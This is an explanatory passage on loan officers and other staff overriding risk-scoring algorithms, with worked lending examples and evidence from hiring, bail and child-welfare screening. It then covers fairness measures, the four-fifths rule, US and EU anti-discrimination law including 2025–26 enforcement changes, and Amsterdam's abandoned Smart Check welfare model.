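Low-side override rate = approvals below the cut-off ÷ all applicants below the cut-off

High-side override rate = refusals above the cut-off ÷ all applicants above the cut-off

Suppose the example lender's officers approve 720 of the 1,300 applicants who score from 190 to 209, and the algorithm's recommendation stands in every other case. In total, 4,100 applicants score below the cut-off of 210, so the low-side rate is 17.6% and the high-side rate is zero. Other ways of counting the same 720 approvals give very different figures.

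| What the lender counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approvals below 210, as the OCC recommended | 720 / 4,100 | 17.6% |
| Approvals below 190, leaving out the review band | 0 / 2,800 | 0% |
| Overrides among all applications | 720 / 10,000 | 7.2% |
| Approvals among the files that officers reviewed | 720 / 1,300 | 55.4% |

Banks that left out the review band would have reported an override rate of 0%. The OCC objected because the band contains the marginal applicants, and overrides there help to show how well the score predicts whether they will repay. If the applicants whom officers approve at 200 repay much better than the score predicts, the officers are using information that a better model could include, and a bank that leaves these approvals out of its figures will miss this.

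The OCC has withdrawn the bulletin, so these formulas are no longer official guidance. The replacement, issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, does not mention overrides. Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices, according to a footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Under the *Fair Lending* handbook, examiners also ask a bank for the number of high-side and low-side overrides of each type, so a bank still has reason to count them.

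### Is there a maximum?

The OCC wanted banks to set their own maximum level of overrides and gave no figure. It thought the right level depended on the type of loan, whether the score was binding or only advisory, and how recently the bank had switched from human judgement to scoring. It accepted that overrides might exceed the usual level during such a switch, until staff trusted the new system.

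Many bankers nevertheless believed there was a 10% limit. In Compliance Action (1999), a trade publication, a reader asked whether examiners would look for discrimination once a lender overrode more than 10% of its scores. The answer was that this was "the word on the street", at least about the OCC, but was not in the written examination procedures. The 2023 handbook doesn't give a number either, though it lists "excessive overrides" as a warning sign. The 10% limit is an informal rule among practitioners, and whether a lender exceeds it can depend on how the rate is calculated. The example lender in the table is over the limit by the OCC's formula but under it as a share of all applications.

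Compliance Action suggested that lenders audit their overrides at 5% or less, looking for branches or individual loan officers that depart from the score unusually often. This treats the limit as a warning, which fits the OCC's advice to watch override levels for signs that the model is missing an important factor.

A limit can also bar any further overrides once it is reached. If the example lender capped its low-side override rate at 10%, officers could approve 410 applicants in the band and would have to refuse the other 310 they now approve. Under the 2017 European guidance, those refusals would look solely automated.

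A hard stop also changes how officers should treat the cases they do approve. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker with a fixed number of overrides to use over a fixed period. The caseworker should override only if the gain exceeds the value of keeping the override for later. With one override left and two cases to go, that value is the average gain expected from the last case, counting cases with nothing to gain as zero.

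Suppose a loan officer is in that position, half of all files offer no gain, and an override in the other half is worth 600 on average, so waiting is worth 300. The officer reads the first file and puts the chance of default at 12%. Refusing would cost an expected 880 and approving 600, so approval would save 280. The officer should still refuse, because waiting is worth 20 more. If the same applicant had come second and the officer still had the override, the officer should approve. A cap can therefore make someone's outcome depend on their place in the queue, which would be hard to justify to that person.

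Pokharel and colleagues prove that the size of the gains does not affect how often an ideal decision-maker overrides, because doubling every gain also doubles the value of waiting. The spread of the gains does affect it. An ideal decision-maker saves overrides when a few cases offer very large gains, and uses them early when most gains are similar.

The researchers compared this model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign households to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. Overrides shifted towards a service soon after places in it opened up, and they were most common on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. Staffing and intake schedules could also explain the timing. The researchers had to infer the standard rule from past assignments, and they did not test whether the overrides helped anyone.

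### Rescue or prejudice?

An officer who can override a score can approve a good applicant whom the score misjudges, but can also bring back the prejudice that a uniform score was supposed to keep out. Five contributors debated this trade-off for a Federal Reserve committee in Community Investments' *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003).

Stanley Longhofer, an economist at Wichita State University, argued that mortgage lending will always need some human judgement. He gave the example of an applicant who missed payments during a documented illness and has since recovered. Such circumstances are too rare and varied for a model to learn from, and Longhofer cited research suggesting that they are more common in applications from minority and lower-income households. Without human judgement, lenders would have to either refuse the unclear cases, which would hurt these households most,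 or approve more of them and raise prices to cover the losses, which would also hurt people on low incomes.

Longhofer rejected the word "override" for mortgages. In his account, a scoring model sorts applications into yes, no and maybe, and people decide the maybes, so there is no earlier decision to override. This contradicts the OCC's rule for counting cases in a review band. Longhofer describes the officer's job well, since nobody expects an officer to refuse every applicant in the band. But a lender that wants to know whether its cut-off is set correctly still has to compare those approvals with the decisions that applying the cut-off would have produced.

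Dan Immergluck of Grand Valley State University agreed that overrides could be useful but stressed the danger of discrimination. He cited Deposit Guaranty, a lender found to have favoured non-minority applicants in its overrides. He also warned that a lender can leave overrides to mortgage brokers, who then make discriminatory exceptions that barely appear in the lender's own figures.

Kevin Stein of the California Reinvestment Committee, a coalition of community groups, feared unequal treatment too. But he also complained that many second reviews were "more theoretical than real" and merely confirmed the refusal. Longhofer agreed that judgement can let bias back in, and that lenders may be too reluctant to reverse a refusal because the review takes effort and investors may not want to buy the loan.

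The contributors therefore disagreed mainly about which failure is more common, rather than about what overrides can do. None of them reported how often borrowers repaid loans that staff had approved against the score, so they could not settle whether overrides were helping the right people.

### Choices in an override policy

A lender first has to decide who may override. The OCC asked for clear guidelines on this, and Stein wanted to restrict overrides to a few senior staff, because similar applicants are more likely to be treated differently when many people can make exceptions. But a senior manager may never speak to the applicant, so a lender could let the officer who knows the file propose an override and a senior colleague approve it.

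The policy must also specify which reasons justify an override. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices*, advice from a company that sells credit scores, recommends giving each override a reason code and avoiding vague ones such as "miscellaneous". The OCC's handbook treats frequent use of vague codes as a warning sign, along with long lists of criteria that have no weights. A long list lets an officer find a reason for almost any decision. A lender could keep the list short and require a written explanation for any reason outside it, since a short list may exclude the unusual facts that justify having overrides. If the same reason keeps appearing in these explanations, such as years of rent paid on time, the lender can consider adding that factor to the model.

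Requiring a second signature makes overrides slower and harder to get, including good ones. The requirement can also apply in only one direction. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home is 18 or above, the system labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Even so, workers investigated only 66% of these cases.

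Finally, a lender can allow overrides only in the affected person's favour. Second reviews often work this way. Michael LaCour-Little of Wells Fargo Home Mortgage noted in the 2003 debate that they typically cover applications that the lender would refuse based on the score. At Fifth Third Bank, according to its vice president Chris Aldridge, a committee met weekly to review every refused mortgage application from a minority applicant. US lenders may not offer different services on the basis of race, so limiting the review to minority applicants carries a legal risk that reviewing all refusals would avoid.

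Lenders have good reason to treat the two directions differently. Someone who meets the lender's standard and is refused on an officer's hunch has a strong complaint, and the lender will never learn whether that person would have repaid. FICO suggests that a lender with many high-side overrides approve a small share of these applicants to see whether they repay. But banning such refusals completely would go too far. Longhofer points out that a strong applicant may lose a job suddenly before the loan goes through, and an officer who knows this should be able to stop the loan.

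Outside lending, it may be unclear whom an override favours. A call worker who decides not to investigate spares the parents an intrusion but may leave the child in danger.

### Do overrides improve decisions?

In hiring, more frequent overrides of the algorithm went with worse results. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could hire against the test's recommendation. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who did so more often ended up with workers who left sooner. Exceptions based on valuable knowledge about the candidates should have improved the results. However, how long workers stay is only one measure of a good hire.

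Bail decisions are harder to assess because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) developed a method for this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that the sample contained only 62 judges, so about six did better. According to the review, there is suggestive evidence that these judges are better at picking out relevant signals from additional information.

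*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* recounts an older British study by Dhami and Ayton, which found that a simple decision tree with a handful of cues could accurately model bail decisions. This may help explain why so few judges add anything, since a judge who relies on a few obvious facts is unlikely to know much that the algorithm does not.

The results for judges suggest giving override authority to people with a good record rather than to everyone in a given post. This would be difficult for a lender because luck has a large effect on default rates over small numbers of loans. An officer who approves 50 applicants, each with a 16.7% chance of default, will have between 4 and 13 defaults about 95% of the time. Two equally skilled officers could therefore have 5 and 12 defaults.

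Other evidence from the courts is more favourable to human judgement. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports early results from the first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that US judges use in pretrial decisions. The results suggest that its recommendations may be harsher than necessary. If so, some judges who were more lenient than the tool were correcting it. That conclusion depends partly on how one weighs unnecessary detention against releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime.

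An override can also serve a purpose the algorithm was not built for. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that a risk tool used in sentencing in Virginia would have led to longer sentences for young people if judges had followed it, but they often did not. A study that measured only how well judges predicted reoffending might count this leniency as a mistake, though a court may have good reasons to be lenient with the young. In other places, judges' overrides have widened racial gaps.

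The most encouraging field evidence comes from the Allegheny hotline, which launched a risk model in August 2016. After the launch, a technical fault fed some wrong inputs into the model, so workers sometimes saw incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017.

Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those mislabelled as mandatory. They were better at compensating for errors when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families decided to provide services in more than half of the investigated cases with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases. This suggests that the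 workers had noticed real problems, although the social workers may have relied on some of the same information.

The workers still investigated more than half of the cases that mistakenly carried the mandatory label. The study also does not show that they could do better than a correctly calculated score, because the researchers used the corrected score as their main standard. The workers could, however, notice when a score did not fit the facts. They had heard the call, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records, which were often right even when the model's input was wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether workers trained after its launch would do as well.

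The results for the call workers may differ from those for hiring and bail because the call workers had a separate source of facts to check the score against, while the managers and most of the judges were trying to predict people's behaviour better than a working algorithm could. However, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in when recommendations were at their least accurate. Allowing people to intervene therefore does not ensure that they will do so in the right cases.

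Informational overrides therefore have the best support for the example lender. An officer who compares an income figure with a payslip is doing much the same as the call workers, while one who approves someone after a pleasant conversation is closer to the hiring managers.

### What a high or near-zero rate can mean

A high override rate may mean that the model leaves out something important. LaCour-Little called it a possible sign that the lender should redevelop the score, and FICO draws the same conclusion if overrides increase over time. But the cause may also be one overconfident officer, a branch with its own habits or staff who do not yet trust a new system.

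Frequent overrides also make it harder to judge the model. The FDIC points out that officers who approve people below the cut-off or refuse people above it use information that the score does not contain. If they refuse the weakest applicants just above 210, the rest will repay better than the score predicted, and the model will seem too cautious in that range. A lender needs to analyse overridden cases separately to avoid this.

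Results can distinguish useful overrides from harmful ones, but only if the comparison is fair. FICO's rule of thumb is that low-side overrides, which are loans approved despite a score below the cut-off, should perform no worse than loans just above it. Compliance Action argued that if loans made against the score are over-represented among a bank's bad debts, the scoring system is working and the loan officer's judgement is at fault. That test is too strict, because applicants below the cut-off are riskier than average and can be over-represented among defaults even if officers choose well.

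In the lending example, the chance of default at the cut-off is 16.7%, so the 720 approvals should produce no more than 120 defaults. At exactly 120, the 600 good loans save 600,000 and the bad ones lose 600,000. The officers have then done no better than if they had refused everyone, and the lender has spent 390,000 on reviews. To cover that cost, the approvals must produce no more than 55 defaults. If officers picked the 720 at random from the band, they could expect 144 defaults. The override rate is 17.6% however many of the loans default.

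An override rate close to zero is just as ambiguous. The score may be so good that officers rarely find a reason to disagree. They may be too rushed to look for one, or managers may discourage overrides, as happened in the Polish job centres. Automation bias can also keep the rate low. The figure may also be misleading because the lender leaves out its review band or because brokers make the exceptions.

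If the example lender's officers reviewed all 1,300 files in the band and refused every applicant, the lender would pay 390,000 a month for decisions the algorithm would have made anyway. It would also have no overrides to show a regulator who asked whether the officers had any real influence.

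## Building a fairness filter

Loan officers override scores one file at a time and may never see the monthly totals for each group. At the cut-off of 210, the algorithm approves 5,000 of group A's 8,000 applicants and 900 of group B's 2,000. The approval rates are 62.5% and 45%, so the selection-rate ratio is 45 / 62.5 = 0.72. The lender chooses in advance which groups a fairness filter compares, which measure and limit it uses, where it acts, and what happens when it is triggered. These choices determine whether the filter responds to a ratio of 0.72.

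### Which groups, and who belongs to them

The first list of characteristics for a fairness filter can come from discrimination law. According to the OCC's handbook, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination by race or colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. It also protects people who live partly on public assistance or who have used their consumer-credit rights. The Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, adds disability and having children but leaves out marital status, age and public assistance. A bank that offers both personal loans and mortgages therefore needs a separate list for each.

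These lists leave gaps. In *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et décisions algorithmiques*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) warns that AI can sort people into new categories that don't correlate with any protected characteristic. Such sorting may be legal and still unfair, for example if it deepens social inequality. A filter also misses unfairness to combined groups that nobody has defined. For example, women from an ethnic minority may do badly even when women overall and the minority overall do well.

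The lender then has to find out who belongs to which group. For most US loans other than mortgages, it may not ask applicants about their race or sex. One exception is a self-test, a study that a lender runs to check its own compliance. The checklist in FDIC's *Fair Lending — Appendix* covers whether the lender wrote a plan with the test's purpose, method and dates, told applicants that answering was voluntary, and kept the answers apart from the loan files. The results are privileged, so examiners should not request them, but the lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses them.

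A self-test keeps applicants' answers about their group separate from the loan decision, so it suits an audit but not a live filter. A "fairness shield" needs each applicant's group at the moment of decision, when the people and software deciding the loan are not supposed to have access to it.

The EU's GDPR treats ethnic origin as sensitive data, but not sex or age. A lender can therefore compare men and women fairly easily but needs a special legal ground to compare ethnic groups. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, provides such a ground for companies that build high-risk systems. They may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

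### Three measures of fairness

In the formulas below, P(*x* | *y*) means the share of people in situation *y* for whom *x* is true.

*Equal selection rates*, also called statistical parity, require the same approval rate in each group:

P(approved | A) = P(approved | B)

*Equal error rates*, also called equalized odds, require the algorithm to make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups:

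P(refused | would repay, A) = P(refused | would repay, B)

P(approved | would default, A) = P(approved | would default, B)

*Calibration within groups* requires a score to mean the same risk whoever has it. For every score *s*:

P(default | *s*, A) = P(default | *s*, B) = the chance of default that the lender assigns to *s*

To compare the measures, suppose that 40% of applicants below 190 would default, 20% of those from 190 to 209, and 5% of those at 210 or above. These shares are the same in both groups, so the score is calibrated, at least by band. The cut-off of 210 then gives these results:

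| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Would default, among all applicants | 15.6% | 21.3% |
| Approved | 62.5% | 45% |
| Refused, among those who would repay | 29.6% | 45.7% |
| Approved, among those who would default | 20% | 10.6% |
| Default, among those approved | 5% | 5% |

The lender is right that approved borrowers default equally often in both groups, but a good borrower in group B is also right that the algorithm refuses people like her far more often than good borrowers in group A. The refusal rates differ, without any error in the calculation, because a larger share of group B has low scores, so a larger share of its good borrowers falls below the cut-off.

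The same dispute arose over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Narayanan notes that COMPAS satisfied other fairness criteria, including calibration.

### Why all three cannot hold

Let *r* be the share of a group that would repay, *t* the share of those good borrowers whom the algorithm approves, and *f* the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves. The group's approval rate is

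*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*.

Equal error rates mean that *t* and *f* are the same in both groups. The gap between the approval rates is then

(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)(*t* − *f*).

If the groups repay at different rates, this gap is zero only when *t* = *f*, meaning the algorithm approves good and bad borrowers equally often and is no better than a lottery at telling them apart. So any algorithm that can tell them apart cannot have both equal error rates and equal selection rates.

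Calibration runs into the same difficulty. For every approved borrower who defaults, the number who repay is

*rt* / ((1 − *r*)*f*).

If the groups have the same *t* and *f* but different values of *r*, this number differs between them, so an approval means a different risk in each. A perfect algorithm, with *t* = 1 and *f* = 0, would avoid this problem, but it would still approve the groups at different rates. No approval rule can meet all three standards when the groups' repayment rates differ.

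The lender therefore has to decide which inequality matters most. Equal selection rates are the easiest to check, because they require no information about repayment. But a lender can achieve them while approving the wrong people in group B, as long as it approves enough of them. Equal error rates protect good borrowers more directly, but the lender has to estimate the error rates because it rarely learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Calibration fits the lender's interest in pricing risk, but on its own it does nothing for the good borrowers in group B whom the algorithm refuses.

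Tests of error rates and calibration also don't check whether the recorded outcome is the right thing to measure. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes an employer that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If immigrants are poorer on average and live further from work, that definition puts them at a disadvantage even when they do the job better. A model could predict lateness equally well for immigrants and others, and so pass both tests, even though lateness is the wrong measure of a good employee.

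### The four-fifths rule

The usual limit for the selection-rate ratio comes from US hiring, so lenders who use it are applying a rough guide from another field. In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job-discrimination law, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. It does not prove discrimination, because the employer can still show that its procedure is valid for the job. A ratio above 0.8 does not guarantee safety either, since smaller differences can count if they are statistically and practically significant.

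The rule works badly with small numbers. Suppose a branch receives 40 applications from group A and 10 from group B each month, and every applicant has a 60% chance of approval. If the branch approves 24 people in group A, it needs five approvals in group B to pass. Chance alone produces four or fewer about 17% of the time, so a branch that treats both groups equally would fail about one month in six.

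With large numbers of applicants, a gap can pass the rule even when it is too large to be due to chance. If the example lender lowered its cut-off to 190 for everyone, it would approve 75% of group A and 60% of group B. The ratio would be exactly 0.80, which passes, but the 15-point gap would be about 12 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation at these volumes.

Ferrara proposes replacing the fixed limit with a statistical test that adapts to the size of the group. For large groups, the test divides the gap by its standard error. For small ones, it uses Bayesian inference, which gives a range of plausible gaps instead of a single figure. The method also calculates the smallest disparity detectable in a group of a given size. The data cannot settle whether a smaller disparity exists, so a result below that threshold is inconclusive rather than a pass.

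A significance test doesn't show how large a gap is acceptable. At 10,000 applications a month, a three-point gap would be statistically significant, but the lender might reasonably choose not to act on it. The lender therefore needs one threshold for the size of the gap and another for statistical certainty, plus a rule for pooling several months of data when a group is small.

### What it costs to change the cut-off

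Without a review, approving an applicant between 190 and 209 costs the lender an average of 200 more than refusing (0.2 × 5,000 − 0.8 × 1,000). The lender can approve everyone in this band or only those in group B.

| Cut-off | Approved, A | Approved, B | Ratio | Good borrowers refused, A | Good borrowers refused, B | Monthly cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 210 for all | 62.5% | 45% | 0.72 | 29.6% | 45.7% | 0 |
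| 190 for all | 75% | 60% | 0.80 | 17.8% | 30.5% | 260,000 |
| 210 for A, 190 for B | 62.5% | 60% | 0.96 | 29.6% | 30.5% | 60,000 |

Lowering the cut-off for everyone adds 1,300 approvals and costs 1,300 × 200 = 260,000 a month. It only just reaches the four-fifths threshold, because 1,000 of the new borrowers belong to group A. Lowering the cut-off for group B alone costs less than a quarter as much and treats good borrowers in the two groups almost equally. But two people with a score of 200 would then get different decisions because they belong to different groups.

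A lender can also improve the ratio without helping anyone. If it refused another 500 people in group A, that group's approval rate would fall to 56.25% and the ratio would rise to 0.80. A filter that tracks only the ratio would accept this, so the lender should track each group's approval rate as well.

### When the law allows different treatment

US law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from *disparate impact*, in which a neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others. A separate cut-off for group B is disparate treatment if the groups differ by race or sex. According to the OCC's handbook, a bank may not apply different standards based on such characteristics when deciding whether to extend credit.

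Age is a partial exception. ECOA permits banks to favour applicants aged 62 or over. According to the FDIC, a lender may also use a separate scorecard for young adults, typically those under a cutoff between 25 and 30, which gives less weight to how long they have held a job. The lender has to show that such a scoring system is statistically sound.

Another exception, for special purpose credit programmes, has narrowed. These programmes allowed lenders to design loans for disadvantaged groups, but a rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued on 22 April 2026 bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). In August, seven federal agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged such programmes (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

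Hiring law is equally strict. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cut-offs on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Employers with affirmative action plans could once defend themselves by showing that they had relied in good faith on the EEOC's 1979 guidelines. The EEOC rescinded those guidelines on 29 June 2026, ending that defence, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026).

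EU law also distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, which covers services offered to the public, a lender may not treat someone less favourably because of ethnic origin. As under the UK's Equality Act, a neutral rule that disadvantages an ethnic group must pursue a legitimate aim by proportionate means. The single cut-off of 210 would have to meet that standard. Avoiding losses from bad loans is a good argument for the cut-off, but the lender would still need to consider whether a less harmful method could achieve this.

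The directive also lets member states adopt positive action, meaning measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin. It is doubtful that this would allow a lower cut-off. In cases about women applying for jobs, the CJEU rejected automatic preference in *Kalanke* (1995) and preference for a less qualified candidate in *Abrahamsson* (2000). A lender that approves someone in group B at 195 and refuses someone in group A at 205 comes close to doing both. In 2011 the court also struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums, even though the exemption required relevant and accurate statistics to support the difference.

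### Less discriminatory alternatives

A disparate-impact claim over hiring has three steps in US law. The complainant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact. This last step gives organisations a reason to look for such alternatives before anyone sues.

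Lowering the example lender's cut-off to 190 is a weak candidate because it would cost 260,000 a month, which makes it hard to call equally effective. Correcting missing credit limits, the error that led the lender to refuse the applicant who scored 200, is a much stronger candidate. Suppose this lifts 100 group B applicants from below 210 to above it, and their true chance of default is 10%. Approving them instead of refusing them would save the lender an average of 400 each, or 40,000 a month before the cost of checking. Group B's approval rate would rise to 50% and the ratio to 0.80.

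The correction would probably help group A too. If it also led to 400 more approvals there, group A's approval rate would be 67.5% and the ratio only 0.74. The lender would have stopped refusing 500 applicants who deserved a loan, but its filter would still trigger a warning. In a case like this, the change is worth making regardless of the ratio.

### How US enforcement changed in 2025 and 2026

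The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules, guidance and enforcement, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* recounts. By 14 July the OCC had removed the concept from its fair-lending handbook. In December the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

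The biggest change for lenders is the CFPB rule of April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. It removed the "effects test", which had been in the credit regulations since 1977, and states that there is no disparate-impact liability under ECOA. The bureau adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry (2026), *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

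The decisive document on employment so far is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June. It declares the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional because they can make an employer liable for unequal results regardless of its likely intent. The office argues that this pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. In its reading, job requirements are presumed to be related to the job, and only irrational or arbitrary ones can create liability.

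The opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still face disparate-impact claims, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC may soon rescind the guidelines themselves. It sent a proposal to do so to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In July, the National Law Review described an official timetable that projected a final decision in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

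Mortgage lenders can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act, and some states recognise disparate impact in their own laws. The rule makes the most difference outside the housing act, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) includes personal loans among the areas affected. The example lender is therefore in the part of the market where federal protection has shrunk most. Courts may yet restore that protection, as the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October 2026 to overturn the changes (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

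The change also creates a risk for lenders and employers that react to a low ratio. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It relies partly on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing that using the results would make it liable.

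But the court also accepted that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. That is a reason to check a model before launch rather than reverse its decisions afterwards. A lender that corrects missing credit limits has a strong legal position whether it does so before or after launch, because the correction makes the scores more accurate for everybody.

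### Where the filter acts

An organisation can respond to a disparity by changing the data, the training or the cut-off, or by flagging cases for a person to decide.

| What changes | How it works | Is group membership used in live decisions? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Correct errors, or give some past cases more weight | No | The improvement may not carry over to new applicants |
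| Training | Penalise the model for differences between groups | No | May reduce accuracy |
| Cut-off | Lower it for everyone, or for one group | Only if the cut-offs differ | Costly if shared, often unlawful if separate |
| Flagging | Alert staff to a disparity or refer affected cases | Only if the flag depends on it | The result depends on what staff do |

*Reweighting* makes some past cases count more than others when the model is trained. Suppose group B makes up 20% of past borrowers and 20% of all borrowers defaulted. If default were unrelated to group, 4% of the records would be group B defaulters. If their actual share of the records is 5%, the developer gives each of those records a weight of 4 / 5 = 0.8. This makes sense when the records are skewed, for example because investigators used to look harder at one group. If group B really defaults more often, the model learns a false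 pattern from the weighted records.

To change the training, a developer can have the model minimise

prediction error + *λ* × the gap between the groups' approval rates.

When *λ* is zero, the model is trained only for accuracy. A larger *λ* puts more weight on narrowing the gap, even if the model makes more errors. Training requires data on group membership, but assessing a new applicant does not, so the same model and cut-off apply to everyone. In the US, the Office of Legal Counsel's argument about purpose could still apply to the choice of *λ*.

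A live shield is the most precise option. The example lender needs only 100 more approvals in group B to reach a ratio of 0.80, and a shield that minimises cost would choose people just below 210, where approving costs barely more than refusing. This would cost under 20,000 a month, compared with 260,000 for the shared cut-off of 190. It is also the hardest option to defend legally, because those 100 people would get loans on account of their group.

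Flagging avoids this if the alarm leads staff to investigate the system instead of changing individual results. When the monthly ratio drops below the limit, someone with the authority to change the model should first check whether the gap could be chance, then whether it comes from one branch, one product or one faulty data field. The lender should set a deadline for this investigation so that staff have to respond to the alarm, and record what it found and which alternatives it rejected. If the lender refers individual cases to reviewers instead, they may reduce or increase the disparity.

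### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to correct a biased model, Smart Check, by reweighting its data. The city wanted the model to pick out welfare applications that an investigator should examine for errors or fraud. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) follows the project.

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 earlier investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. Even so, the first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. Other facts in a file can act as proxies for nationality, so leaving it out had not removed its influence. The team then reweighted the training data, and in its tests the gap largely disappeared.

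In 2023 the city ran a three-month pilot with real applications, and the bias shifted so that the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city abandoned the project after spending about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

The correction that worked on the old cases failed on new ones, possibly because the old cases involved people whom officials had chosen to investigate, who may differ from ordinary applicants. With three months of data, chance could also explain the difference, particularly in small groups. The fairness test before launch was a poor guide to what the model would do in use. The pilot was the more valuable safeguard because it compared the model with the caseworkers it was meant to improve on and gave the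 city a reason to stop.

### Is algorithmic fairness a category error?

Narayanan would object that even a successful correction might have left the main questions unanswered. In his view, "fairness" can refer to the statistics of an algorithm or to the whole system that makes the decisions, including the organisation and the people subject to it. He argues that only the whole system can treat people justly or unjustly, so asking whether an algorithm is fair is a category error.

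His best example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tried Retorio, a tool that assesses applicants on video, the same recording scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. A tool that works no better than a random number generator can easily pass a fairness test, because it would select every group at the same rate and make equally many mistakes about each. Applicants would still have to perform for an assessment that measures nothing relevant to the job.

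Narayanan also notes that such tools are common in retail and call-centre hiring but rare in hiring software engineers. The burden falls mainly on people with low incomes, which no audit of a single tool would reveal. He calls algorithmic fairness "a bandage for a bandage", because it patches a tool that covers up a broken hiring process. In other cases the main fault is that people cannot appeal, and he cites the Dutch welfare-fraud scandal that led the government to resign in 2021.

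Narayanan's last objection is that democratic politics should decide how much of a disparity to remove. In 2016 Amazon used a data-driven system to choose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery, and white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a chosen neighbourhood. Some fairness formula would support almost any answer to how much of that gap Amazon should close. The example lender's limit of 0.80 is also a political decision, and no calculation in this section justifies it.

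The best reply starts from his own view, argued with his co-authors on *Fairness and Machine Learning*, that fairness measures can serve as diagnostics but never as constraints to satisfy. Diagnostics led Amazon to scrap a résumé screener that was biased against women, and British police to alter a risk tool that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. A lender can also calculate its ratio from the loans it finally grants, after every referral, override and appeal. That figure describes the whole decision system and not just the algorithm, so his charge of a category error does not apply to it.

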